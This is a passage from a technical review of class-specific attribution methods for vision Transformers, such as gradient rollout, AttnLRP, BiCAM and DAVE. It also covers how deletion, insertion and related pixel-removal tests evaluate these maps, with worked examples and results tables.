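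| Layers passed | Target "dog": dog, cat | Target "cat": dog, cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.752, 0.248 | 0.744, 0.256 |

After three layers, three quarters of the relevance in the map for "cat" is on the dog. Much the same convergence blurs rollout, except that LRP starts with a class vector and averages out its effect.

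The effect was very strong in real networks. On VGG-16, a convolutional network, Sixt and colleagues drew maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph, and the two were almost indistinguishable. They also compared maps for the true class and a random class on 200 images, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical maps. The affected methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it stops at the last convolutional layer instead of passing relevance through the whole network.

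Negative relevance can keep the maps for different classes distinct. Suppose each layer instead passes a unit's relevance to the matching unit below with weight 1 and to the other unit with weight −0.5. After three layers, the scores for dog and cat are (1.75, −1.625) when the target is "dog" and (−1.625, 1.75) when it is "cat". Each map is now positive only on the target animal.

An experiment with DeepLIFT, the only method with modified backward rules that passed all of Sixt and colleagues' tests, supports this explanation. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they pass through a layer. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. Including negative terms isn't enough to prevent convergence, since a common LRP setting that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones still converged.

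Contrastive LRP makes the target class's map more class-specific by subtracting the map for all other classes. Sixt and colleagues object that the two maps have still converged, so the method only enlarges the small difference between them.

None of these studies measured this convergence on a vision Transformer, but the nearly identical LRP maps that Chefer and colleagues found are consistent with it. Their method also removes negative values in every layer and multiplies non-negative matrices, but unlike LRP, it uses class gradients to build each matrix. The matrices therefore change with the class, so the pattern they converge to can differ between "dog" and "cat".

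Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute that rank-one convergence is the general cause. Guided backpropagation and RectGrad, two methods that filter gradients, do not multiply non-negative matrices, yet randomising the model's upper layers also hardly changes their maps. Zheng and colleagues argue that all these methods combine the weights of active neurons in a way that partly reconstructs the input image. On VGG-16, they found that replacing upper-layer weights with random ones left the maps largely intact, while setting most of those weights to zero changed the maps considerably. They interpret the rank-one account as predicting no change in either case, so they take this as evidence against it.

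The two accounts conflict less than this suggests. Sixt and colleagues had already said that guided backpropagation fails in a different way. The theorem also requires matrices that mix information well, and a layer of mostly zeros may not. The input-reconstruction account covers more methods, but the theorem is still a good explanation for the version of LRP it describes.

Signed maps are useful on images with several objects because they can separate the target from the other objects. In the image of the elephant and the zebra, BiCAM gives the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative ones when the target is "tusker", and the reverse when it is "zebra". The IoU between its negative scores and the non-target objects was 0.26 on VOC but only 0.11 on COCO. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares signed and unsigned versions of another method and recommends the signed one for datasets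 with several labels per image, such as VOC and COCO, and the unsigned one for datasets with one label per image.

### When similar maps are correct

An image's maps for two classes should differ only as much as the model's evidence for those classes differs. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid of photographs that includes two dogs of different breeds. A convolutional network classified each dog correctly when given its photograph alone, but in the grid, features of the lower-right dog also influenced the logit for the upper-left dog's breed. A faithful map for that breed has to highlight both dogs, but a test that checks whether the map falls on the dog of that breed would count the highlighting on the other dog as an error.

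The opposite problem arises when the image contains evidence for only one of the classes. A map for the absent class can then look convincing because there is nothing else to highlight. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) generated images with artificial features that were known to support particular outputs of a network. When an image contained one feature for each output, Grad-CAM highlighted the right one each time. When the image contained only a feature that supported one output and was irrelevant to the other, a correct map for the other output should have left that feature unmarked. Methods that search for important regions by removing parts of the image tended to highlight it anyway.

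A map of one logit may also fail to show why the model preferred one class over a similar one. Suppose a dog's head adds 3 to the "terrier" logit and 2.8 to the "poodle" logit, while its coat adds 1 to "terrier" and nothing to "poodle". The maps for both logits should score the head highest. But the coat accounts for most of the difference between the logits, so a map that explains why the model preferred "terrier" should highlight the coat.

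Williamson and colleagues' method, CASE, removes the part of the Grad-CAM gradient that the target class shares with the classes the model most often confuses with it. Of the methods they tested, only CASE produced maps that differed enough between classes on all four convolutional networks. But on VGG-19, removing the pixels that CASE ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. The model may still depend on evidence that two classes share, even though that evidence doesn't help to separate them.

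## Methods that make attention maps depend on the class

A vision Transformer computes its attention weights before any class score, so a class-specific map needs information from later in the model. Nearly every method gets this information from the gradient of the target logit. Some put the gradient inside rollout's matrices, some use it in a plain sum over layers, and some correct it first. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes the score backward through the model by its own rules. Most published gains were reported by the method's own designers, who also chose the settings and baselines, so the few independent comparisons deserve more weight.

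### Gradients inside rollout

The simplest repair keeps rollout's steps and reweights the attention matrices. For one head, let Aᵢⱼ be the weight with which token i reads from token j, and let

Gᵢⱼ = ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ

be the gradient of the target logit y with respect to that weight. It measures how much the logit would rise if token i read slightly more from token j. Jacob Gildenblat's gradient rollout, released as code in 2020, multiplies each weight by its gradient and averages over the heads, as Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, describe. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Chefer and colleagues proposed a closely related rule at about the same time:

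Ā = I + mean over heads of (G ⊙ R)⁺

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. R contains the relevance that LRP assigns to each attention weight for the target class. The rest of the method works as in rollout.

Most of the method concerns how to compute R. LRP divides the relevance of a sum in proportion to its terms, which becomes unstable when the terms nearly cancel. If a residual connection adds 100 and −99, a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale these shares to about 0.503 and 0.497, which still total 1. But the negative share has become positive, so the method loses some evidence against the class even before it clips negative entries.

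In a follow-up, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced R with the attention weights themselves:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (G ⊙ A)⁺

On ViT-Base and the ImageNet validation set, the two versions scored almost the same, so LRP adds very little here. Removing the least important pixels first gave 54.6 for the simpler rule and 54.2 for the original (higher is better). Removing the most important first gave 17.3 for the simpler rule and 17.0 for the original (lower is better). The simpler rule also needs access only to the attention modules, whereas LRP needs its own code for every type of layer.

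In the last layer of the dog-and-cat example, the gradients for "dog" were +1.0 at the dog patch and −0.6 at the cat patch in both heads. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient and summing over the heads gave 0.8 for the dog patch and −0.48 for the cat patch. The simpler rule sets negative products to zero and averages over the two heads, so the dog patch scores 0.4 and the cat patch 0. For the "cat" logit, the scores are reversed.

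However, clipping negative values to zero hides evidence against a class. Without clipping, the cat patch would have scored −0.24 for "dog", but the map gives it the same score as a patch with no effect. Clipping before averaging can also make a patch appear to support a class when the heads' values cancel out. If one head's product for a patch is +0.4 and another's is −0.4, the patch scores 0.2 instead of 0.

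Gradient weighting also changes the effect of multiplying matrices across layers. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradient-weighted values are typically small, so the identity matrix dominates each factor. Suppose that every row of the twelve gradient-weighted matrices sums to 0.01 before the identity is added. Paths that use attention in only one layer then contribute 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 to the sum of the class token's row. Paths that use it in two layers contribute 66 × 0.0001 = 0.0066, since there are 66 pairs of layers. The map is then close to the sum of the class token's gradient-weighted rows across layers. This avoids most of rollout's blurring, but it also loses most of rollout's ability to trace mixed tokens back to their source patches.

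The balance between short and long paths depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by 10 would leave the ranking of the classes unchanged but make two-layer paths count ten times as much relative to one-layer paths. Longer paths also count some effects twice, because the gradient of a weight in layer 5 already includes how later layers use the information, and multiplying by those layers' matrices includes part of this again.

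An independent test suggests that the benefit depends on the model. Jo and colleagues compared Chefer's method with rollout on 800 ImageNet images. Chefer's method had a clearly better deletion score on ViT-B, but on the larger ViT-L it did worse than rollout on both deletion (0.609 versus 0.564, lower is better) and insertion (0.632 versus 0.694, higher is better). The test doesn't show why the results differ between the two models.

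Putting a gradient into rollout doesn't guarantee a class-specific map. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) uses gradients only to give each head a single weight, proportional to the total size of its gradients. In the example, each head's absolute gradients at the two patches add up to 1.6 for either class, so each head gets a weight of one half and both patches score 0.4, as in rollout. The map can differ between classes only if the heads' shares of the total gradient differ. Taking absolute values also lets a head that works against the class get as much weight as one that supports it.

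On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images from 200 classes, GMAR still improved a ViT-L's deletion score from 12.17 to 10.62 and its insertion score from 11.97 to 12.15. But in a later test by the same group, GMAR's class sensitivity rounded to zero. A method can therefore do better than rollout on removal tests without fixing rollout's insensitivity to class.

### Passing relevance through attention

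LRP should keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Attention makes this difficult because its output O = AV is a product of two quantities that both depend on the tokens. If LRP assigned the full relevance of their product to both the attention weight and the value vector, the total would double.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each factor half. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the relevance of an attention weight is

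R(Aᵢⱼ) = ½ Σₖ AᵢⱼVⱼₖ · R(Oᵢₖ) / Oᵢₖ

and the value vectors receive the other half. In the earlier example with an attention weight of 0.4 on each patch, the dog patch contributed +1.2 to the "dog" logit and the cat patch −0.4. The dog patch's weight and value then get 0.6 each, and the cat patch's get −0.2 each. The four shares add up to 0.8, the same as the two contributions, and the evidence against "dog" keeps its sign.

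The relevance of the attention weights must then pass through the softmax to the raw scores x that produced them. AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation of the softmax at the given scores:

R(xⱼ) = xⱼ (Rⱼ − aⱼ Σₖ Rₖ)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and Rⱼ is the relevance of that weight. Each bracket subtracts the weight's proportional share of the total relevance from its own relevance. If the class token's weight of 0.2 has no relevance, the total is 0.4, and the brackets are 0.44 for the dog patch, −0.36 for the cat patch and −0.08 for the class token. They sum to zero because raising all raw scores equally doesn't change the softmax. The relevance then continues to the queries and keys, so a patch can get credit for directing attention as well as for the content it supplies.

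AttnLRP leaves out one part of the input. The first layer of a ViT receives the sum of a patch's content E and its position embedding P, and a map of the content alone drops the share that belongs to P. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, assign this share explicitly, entry by entry:

R(P) = P · R(E + P) / (E + P)

If one entry has a content value of 3, a position value of 1 and a relevance of 0.8, the content gets 0.6 and the position 0.2. A patch's score is the sum of the positive relevance of its content and position, so the final map again omits evidence against the class.

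They tested the change on ImageNet with three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision Transformers. When they removed the least important pixels first, the score for the predicted class rose by 2.8 points on the base and small models and by 6.3 on the tiny one. Mean IoU with the object rose by 1.3 to 3.1 points. When they removed the most important pixels first, they used maps for both the predicted and the true class on each model, and positional relevance made the score worse in three of these six cases, by at most 1.2 points.

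Maps of positional relevance alone covered more of the object, while AttnLRP's maps highlighted scattered patches. This fits the improvement in IoU, but the combined map is harder to interpret because a patch can score highly for its location rather than what it shows. Anyone checking for a source tag or a watermark would do better to look at the two parts separately.

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, also tested positional relevance, as a rival to their own method. On ViT-Base and 5,000 ImageNet images, it raised the insertion score minus the deletion score from 0.29 to 0.32. Their method, GradSkip, reached 0.45. GradSkip passes relevance backward through attention and the residual connection separately, and it sets each path's share from the data:

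relevance below = β × (relevance passed through attention) + (1 − β) × (relevance left in place)

GradSkip replaces rollout's fixed half-and-half mix with a weight β, which it sets by comparing a block's output with its input, each multiplied by the gradient. According to the paper, a block that only copies its input should contribute very little. But if the output includes the residual connection, as the paper's wording suggests, that block's output equals its input, so β is one half, the same share as in rollout.

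GradSkip also uses absolute values throughout, so a patch that lowers the target logit by 1 counts as much as one that raises it by 1. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, this could make the map for "dog" highlight the cat. The reported tests cover faithfulness and localization but don't compare maps for different classes of the same image.

### Sums over layers

If multiplication across layers adds little once gradients are in the matrices, a method can leave it out. AGCAM, LeGrad and BiCAM all add up scores from separate layers and heads. Let a be an attention weight on a patch, x the raw score behind it and g the gradient of the target logit with respect to a. The methods differ in what they add:

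| Method | Term for each head and layer | Negative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AGCAM | sigmoid(x) · g⁺ | removed |
| LeGrad | g⁺ | removed |
| BiCAM | a · g | kept |

BiCAM computes g from the value vectors and the gradient at the head's output. That output is the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors, so the effect of one attention weight on the logit is the dot product of the patch's value vector with this gradient. A patch with a high weight but a very short value vector therefore scores close to zero, which corrects one of rollout's main faults.

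In the last layer of the dog-and-cat example, averaging over the two heads gives these scores for "dog":

| Method | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout or GMAR | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chefer's simpler rule | 0.4 | 0 |
| LeGrad | 1.0 | 0 |
| BiCAM, with the model's own weights | 0.4 | −0.24 |

*LeGrad* (2024) uses the gradient itself as the explanation. A large attention weight alone can't make a background patch bright, but the map also doesn't show how much attention a patch received. In the example, the dog patch would still score 1.0 if its attention weights were 0.001, as long as the gradients stayed the same.

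LeGrad has done well in independent testing. In Jo and colleagues' test on ViT-L, it had the best deletion (0.343) and insertion (0.805) scores of nine methods. But most of the images in that test show a single main object. On grids of four photographs, LeGrad barely outperformed a class-agnostic map when the model was DINO.

AGCAM multiplies the sigmoid of the raw scores by gradients with respect to the softmax weights. Strictly, it should use gradients with respect to the sigmoid values. Leem and Seo argue that the two gradients are nearly equal because the conversion factor between them, a(1 − a) for the softmax weight a divided by the same expression for the sigmoid value, is close to 1. But the factor can vary widely. If two patches have raw scores of 0 and 3 and attention weights of 0.005 and 0.1, their factors are about 0.02 and 2. AGCAM's map is therefore better understood as a deliberate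 mixture of two normalisations than as an approximation of the model's computation.

The mixture finds objects well. Using a fine-tuned ViT-Base on VOC photographs with more than one class, Leem and Seo measured an IoU of 0.375 for AGCAM, 0.098 for rollout and 0.122 for Chefer's method.

BiCAM adds up only the last eight of twelve layers, and it divides the raw attention scores by a temperature of 2 before the softmax, which evens out the weights. Su and Luo tested both choices on VOC with ViT-B/16:

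| Setting | IoU | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Last 8 layers, temperature 2 (BiCAM) | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 layers, temperature 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 4 layers, temperature 2 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last layer only, temperature 2 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| Last 8 layers, temperature 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| Last 8 layers, temperature 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

BiCAM's chosen settings give the best localization but not the best faithfulness. Faithfulness was higher with all twelve layers and higher still with a temperature of 3. The model's actual attention weights correspond to a temperature of 1, where IoU falls to 0.105. Much of BiCAM's advantage in localization therefore comes from smoothing rather than from representing the model more accurately.

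BiCAM's lead in faithfulness on ImageNet is only 0.013, which a difference in test procedure could explain. The ImageNet scores that Su and Luo give for rollout, Chefer's method and AGCAM match Leem and Seo's published figures to nearly every decimal place, so they probably come from that paper rather than from new runs. Leem and Seo describe removing pixels, while Su and Luo removed whole patches. BiCAM's leads on the VOC and COCO images with two classes are larger, and the rival scores there don't come from Leem and Seo's tables.

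### Steering rollout with a class map

Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP), from Jo and colleagues, keeps rollout's multiplication and uses a Grad-CAM map to steer it. The method rescales the Grad-CAM scores so that the lowest patch gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and it gives the class token a fixed value of 1. If dⱼ is the value for token j and Ã = A + I, each layer's matrix becomes

Tᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼdⱼ / Σₖ Ãᵢₖdₖ

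The rule in the paper has an extra factor for the receiving token i, meant to favour connections between two relevant tokens. Dividing by the row sum cancels that factor, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge, so Grad-CAM influences only which tokens each token reads from.

Suppose Grad-CAM separates the animals, giving the dog patch 0.26 and the cat patch 0, which rescale to 1 and 0. The class token's last-layer row in Ã is (1.2, 0.4, 0.4) for the class token, dog and cat. DAP turns it into (0.75, 0.25, 0), which removes the cat from the map. But DAP can't recover class information that Grad-CAM has lost. With the earlier gradients, Grad-CAM gave both patches 0.16, so rescaling them would mean dividing zero by zero.

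On ViT-B, Jo and colleagues kept only the top 10 percent of patches and measured how much of the model's confidence in its prediction remained. The share was 63.3 percent for DAP, 57.0 for Grad-CAM and 27.3 for rollout. But applying the Grad-CAM map once, after ordinary rollout, gave 62.9 percent, and AGCAM reached 67.3. Applying that map at every layer mainly made the final maps more concentrated, with the top 10 percent of patches holding 35.8 percent of the total score, up from 27.6 percent when it was applied only at the end. On the smallest model, ViT-T, DAP did worse than plain rollout on deletion, insertion and the share of confidence kept.

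### Correcting the gradient

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from what a patch contributed. The difference is especially large in a Transformer because many of its operations multiply the input by something that itself depends on the input. Take a single number x that passes through a gate a(x), so that the output is a(x) · x. Its derivative has two parts:

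a(x) + a′(x) · x

If x = 2, a = 0.5 and a′ = −1, the output is 1. The derivative is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives a contribution of −3. Using only the derivative's first term, 0.5, gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the output.

*FullGrad*, an older attribution method, led to the standard that multiplying every input and bias by its gradient and adding up the results should give the logit. Buratti and colleagues note that convolutional networks naturally meet this standard but Transformers don't. *LibraGrad* (2024) makes Transformers meet it by removing or rescaling parts of the backward pass, without changing the model's predictions. It is added to other gradient methods rather than producing a separate map, so any clipping or averaging in those methods remains.

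*LibraGrad* improves some attribution methods much more than others. On MLP-Mixer-L, it raised the score of input times gradient from 61.8 to 79.3 in a removal test where random maps score about 50. An adapted Grad-CAM improved from 64.1 to 67.8, and HiResCAM only from 56.1 to 56.7. MLP-Mixer mixes patches with fixed learned weights instead of attention, so these gains must come from corrections to other operations, such as normalisation and activation functions. They don't show how much correcting attention would help.

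Wróbel and colleagues apply the same separation to every layer of a ViT in DAVE. They write each layer as L(X)X plus a constant, where the operator L(X) depends on the input X. The layer's derivative then has one term for the operator and another for how the operator varies with the input. DAVE drops the second term by treating attention weights, normalisation factors and gates as constants during the backward pass. Combining the remaining operators from all layers gives a weight W for each pixel and colour channel.

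These weights still contain traces of the patch grid. To reduce them, DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees and adds a little random noise, computes W, and rotates the result back. It repeats this 50 times and averages:

map = X ⊙ average of τ⁻¹ W(τ(X + ε))

Here τ is the rotation and ε is the noise. The object lines up again after each image is rotated back, but the patch grid ends up at a different angle each time, so averaging weakens the grid.

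On DeiT-III-B, DAVE scored 65.8 percent on grids of four photographs, where a class-agnostic map would get 25 percent. Input times gradient scored 30.0 percent and the best rival 53.8 percent. On object boxes in ordinary photographs, DAVE beat the best rival by only half a point, 82.4 to 81.9. Although Wróbel and colleagues designed DAVE and ran this comparison, the results are informative because most of the benefit appeared in the test that requires class information.

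Because DAVE treats attention as constant, it largely misses features that affect the class by directing attention. Suppose a snout makes the class token attend to an ear, and the ear then supplies the evidence for "dog". DAVE assigns relevance to the ear but largely misses the snout's role. Its averaging captures some of this role because attention changes slightly between the rotated images, but only for changes that small rotations and noise produce. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax, so it can assign relevance to the snout. DAVE also needs 50 forward and backward passes per map. Because it multiplies the weights by the input, a pixel whose normalised value is zero gets a score of zero, however important it is.

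### Contrast with other classes

To show why a model preferred one class to another, Wang and Wang proposed a weighted contrast in 2022. It subtracts the maps of the other classes from the map of the target class t:

contrast map = mapₜ − Σₛ αₛ mapₛ

The sum runs over all classes s other than t. Each weight αₛ is the probability of s divided by the total probability of these classes, so more probable classes get larger weights.

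If "terrier" and "poodle" are the only two classes in the terrier example, the contrast map gives the dog's head a score of 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 and its coat a score of 1, so the map highlights the coat.

For methods that use the gradient linearly, there is no need to compute a map for every class. The gradient of the target probability pₜ already contains the weighted difference:

∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (∇yₜ − Σₛ αₛ∇yₛ)

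The factor in front only changes the map's brightness. One backward pass from the probability instead of the logit is enough, provided the method doesn't clip negative values along the way.

Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the original experiments on VGG-16, a convolutional network, fine-tuned on bird photographs. They selected images where the second most likely class had a probability above 10 percent, then blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as positive for that class. On average, the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 28.8 percent to 46.1 percent with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 75.9 percent with the contrast version. They consider this result unsurprising because the test measures the same probability that the contrast method explains.

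The advantage mostly disappears when one class dominates. On images where the second class had a probability below 10 percent, keeping the positive regions for the top class gave almost the same result with both methods, 98.1 and 97.9 percent. Contrasting the wrong answer directly with the correct class can still help explain a confident mistake.

For vision Transformers, the evidence consists of example images, with no scores reported for the maps. Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on Food-101, a set of food photographs, and found that most Grad-CAM maps, with or without contrast, seemed unrelated to the image. Gildenblat's gradient rollout worked better. On one photograph, it highlighted noodles for "pad thai" and rice for a rice dish, and contrast made the difference clearer. Contrast changed little on another photograph, where one class dominated.

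Combining contrast with rollout can also make evidence against a class appear as support for it. Eriksson and colleagues removed the clipping from gradient rollout to keep negative evidence, but multiplying two negative entries from different layers gives a positive score. For example, entries of −0.2 and −0.3 contribute +0.06. A sum over layers, such as BiCAM's, avoids this because each term contains the gradient only once. Using the gradient of the probability in BiCAM would give exactly the weighted difference between the class maps, apart from brightness.

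## Evaluating a map by removing pixels

A removal test takes pixels out of an image in order of attribution score and records how the model's output changes. If the map is faithful, removing the highest-scored pixels should quickly lower the target class's score, and removing the lowest-scored ones should barely change it. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two best-known versions, deletion and insertion, to avoid relying on human outlines of objects, which a faithful map need not match.

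A model needs a complete image as input, so the removed pixels must be replaced with other values. Many objections to pixel-removal tests arise because the model responds to these new values as well as to the loss of the original pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion starts with the full image and replaces pixels with the fill, highest score first, while recording the probability of the target class. Insertion starts with an image made only of fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. The area under each curve is then the average probability along the way. If there are N pixels or patches and p(k) is the probability after k steps, the formula that Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, give for both tests is

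area = (1/N) Σₖ p(k), for k from 1 to N

A good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

Suppose an image has four patches and the model gives the target class a probability of 0.9. The table shows how this probability changes as we remove the patches in two different orders.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
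| Lowest score first | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

highest first: (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.025) / 4 = 0.319

lowest first: (0.45 + 0.88 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.025) / 4 = 0.664

The difference is 0.345. The formula with p(k) leaves out the starting image and gives smaller areas, 0.2125 and 0.5575, but their difference is also 0.345.

The second row is an insertion curve when read from right to left. Removing the three lowest-scoring patches leaves only the highest-scoring one, which is also the image after the first insertion step. Removing the lowest scores first is therefore the same experiment as inserting the highest scores first, if both use the same fill and record the same output. In practice, the fill or the output often differs. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of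 the image for insertion.

Removing the highest-scored pixels first is also called positive perturbation, and removing the lowest-scored first is called negative perturbation. Chefer and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy over the whole test set instead of the probability for each image, and measured the area under the accuracy curve between 10 and 90 percent of pixels removed. Su and Luo report a faithfulness score equal to the lowest-first area minus the highest-first area, with the 196 patches removed one at a time.

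This difference is easier to interpret than either area alone. It should average zero for a random map, because reversing a random order gives another random order. A single deletion area has no such reference point, so an area of 0.319 could be good for one image and poor for another.

### Testing the sizes of the scores

Removal curves depend only on the order of the scores. A map with patch scores of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 gets the same curves as one with 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, although the second map presents the first two patches as almost equally important.

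Faithfulness correlation does use the sizes. One removes a random set S of patches all at once, records the drop in the model's output f, and adds up the map's scores s for that set. After repeating this for many sets, one computes the correlation between the two:

corr( Σ sᵢ over S, f(image) − f(image without S) )

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed another measure, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). They sort the pixels by score, divide them into K equal groups, and replace one group at a time with the image's mean colour while the other groups stay intact. In each pair of groups, the one with the higher total score should cause the larger drop in probability. If it does, the gap between the two scores counts in the map's favour, and otherwise it counts against the map:

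SaCo = Σ ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|

Both sums run over all pairs, and the result lies between −1 and 1.

In the four-patch image, suppose that removing each patch on its own lowers the probability by 0.40, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.02. Both maps then have the second and third patches in the wrong order. Treating each patch as a group, and using the four single patches as the sets for the correlation, gives these results:

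| Patch scores | Highest-first area | Lowest-first area | Faithfulness correlation | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.319 | 0.664 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.319 | 0.664 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

SaCo penalises the second map more because the two patches that map ranks in the wrong order differ in score by 0.20, rather than 0.05. But SaCo does not account for the sizes of the drops in probability. If removing the first patch lowered the probability by 0.08 instead of 0.40, both SaCo values would stay the same. SaCo therefore tests whether patches with large differences in score are in the right order, not whether those differences are proportional to the effects of removing the patches.

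Wu and colleagues' main argument for SaCo is that it distinguishes random maps from established methods. On three datasets, random maps scored close to zero under SaCo. Under four measures based on cumulative removal, random maps scored about as well as established methods and sometimes beat them, including Chefer's. In one example, a photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30 percent of pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by Chefer's method, by raw attention or at random, and the rest of the curve could not separate the three maps.

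SaCo also has an arbitrary setting, the number of groups, K. Wu and colleagues describe the effect of K on most methods as a slight decline, but changing K can reverse a comparison between two methods. With five groups, Chefer's original method scored 0.568 and ATTCAT, which also combines attention with gradients, scored 0.318. With twenty groups, ATTCAT scored higher, 0.362 to 0.291.

### Images unlike the training data

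A model's output may drop after pixels are removed because those pixels were important, or only because the model was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar appearance.

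Removing scattered single pixels is a harsh test for a convolutional network, and a ViT may react less strongly to losing whole patches. But the experiment shows that a steep deletion curve is weak evidence on its own.

Hooker and colleagues also showed that a completely wrong ranking can look good. They built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class, and removed the features in exactly the wrong order. A linear model's accuracy still fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

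Deletion starts from a real photograph, while insertion starts from an image far from one. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) argues that the first steps largely determine both scores, and therefore treats deletion as more relevant. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion and adds that insertion favours maps that spread over more of the image, because these restore useful secondary information sooner.

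Stopping the removal early keeps the test images closer to real ones. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies remove only 3.6, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels. The resulting curve does not test how the map orders the remaining pixels.

### The choice of fill

Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because blurring a small region doesn't remove it effectively. A good classifier can often reconstruct the missing detail from the surroundings and the remaining colours. For insertion, they started from a blurred image because a constant background gives each restored region a sharp edge that can look like an object. Starting from the blurred image raised the insertion scores of all the methods they tested.

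Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that a model still produces class scores for a black image, so black is not a neutral starting point. In their example, the object detector DETR also draws boxes on a black image around objects that aren't there. A deletion curve therefore ends at whatever probability the model gives the class once the fill has replaced every pixel. "Setting pixels to zero" is also ambiguous, because zero means black before the usual normalisation of the image and the average colour after it.

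Schinagl and colleagues tested nine attribution methods with three fills: black, the mean colour of ImageNet, and a blurred copy of the image. On ViT-B/16, the fill changed the scores considerably but hardly affected the methods' ranking. For example, LeGrad's deletion score was 0.139 with black and 0.205 with blur. AHA, which Schinagl and colleagues propose, had the best deletion score with every fill, but its 0.162 with blur is worse than LeGrad's 0.139 with black. Comparing deletion scores from two papers that used different fills can therefore make the worse method look better.

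The methods' ranking changed more on ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches. For the predicted class, AHA ranked sixth of the nine methods on insertion with a black fill and third with a blurred fill.

Changing the whole protocol had a larger effect. TIS and MDA both find important patches by removing parts of the image, and MDA searches for the order that gives the best removal scores for each image. Averaged over the three fills and all 50,000 validation images, insertion minus deletion on ViT-B/16 was 0.496 for TIS and 0.456 for MDA. Under MDA's own protocol, which uses 5,000 images with confident predictions, black for deletion and an adaptive blur for insertion, MDA led by 0.624 to 0.565. A method that leads under its own protocol can therefore fall behind under another, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fills from that of the selected images.

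### Patches that depend on each other

Removing one patch at a time can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if an ear or a snout is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. In an image that shows both, removing either part alone has no effect, so both would appear unimportant in a single-patch test. SaCo has the same weakness whenever the two parts fall into different groups.

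Cumulative removal can detect such redundancy in only one of the two orders. The table compares a map that ranks both dog parts above a patch of grass with one that ranks the snout last. It also includes a model that needs the ear and the snout together.

| Model needs | Order of scores | Highest first | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear or snout | ear, snout, grass | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
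| Ear or snout | ear, grass, snout | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Ear and snout | ear, snout, grass | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Ear and snout | ear, grass, snout | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

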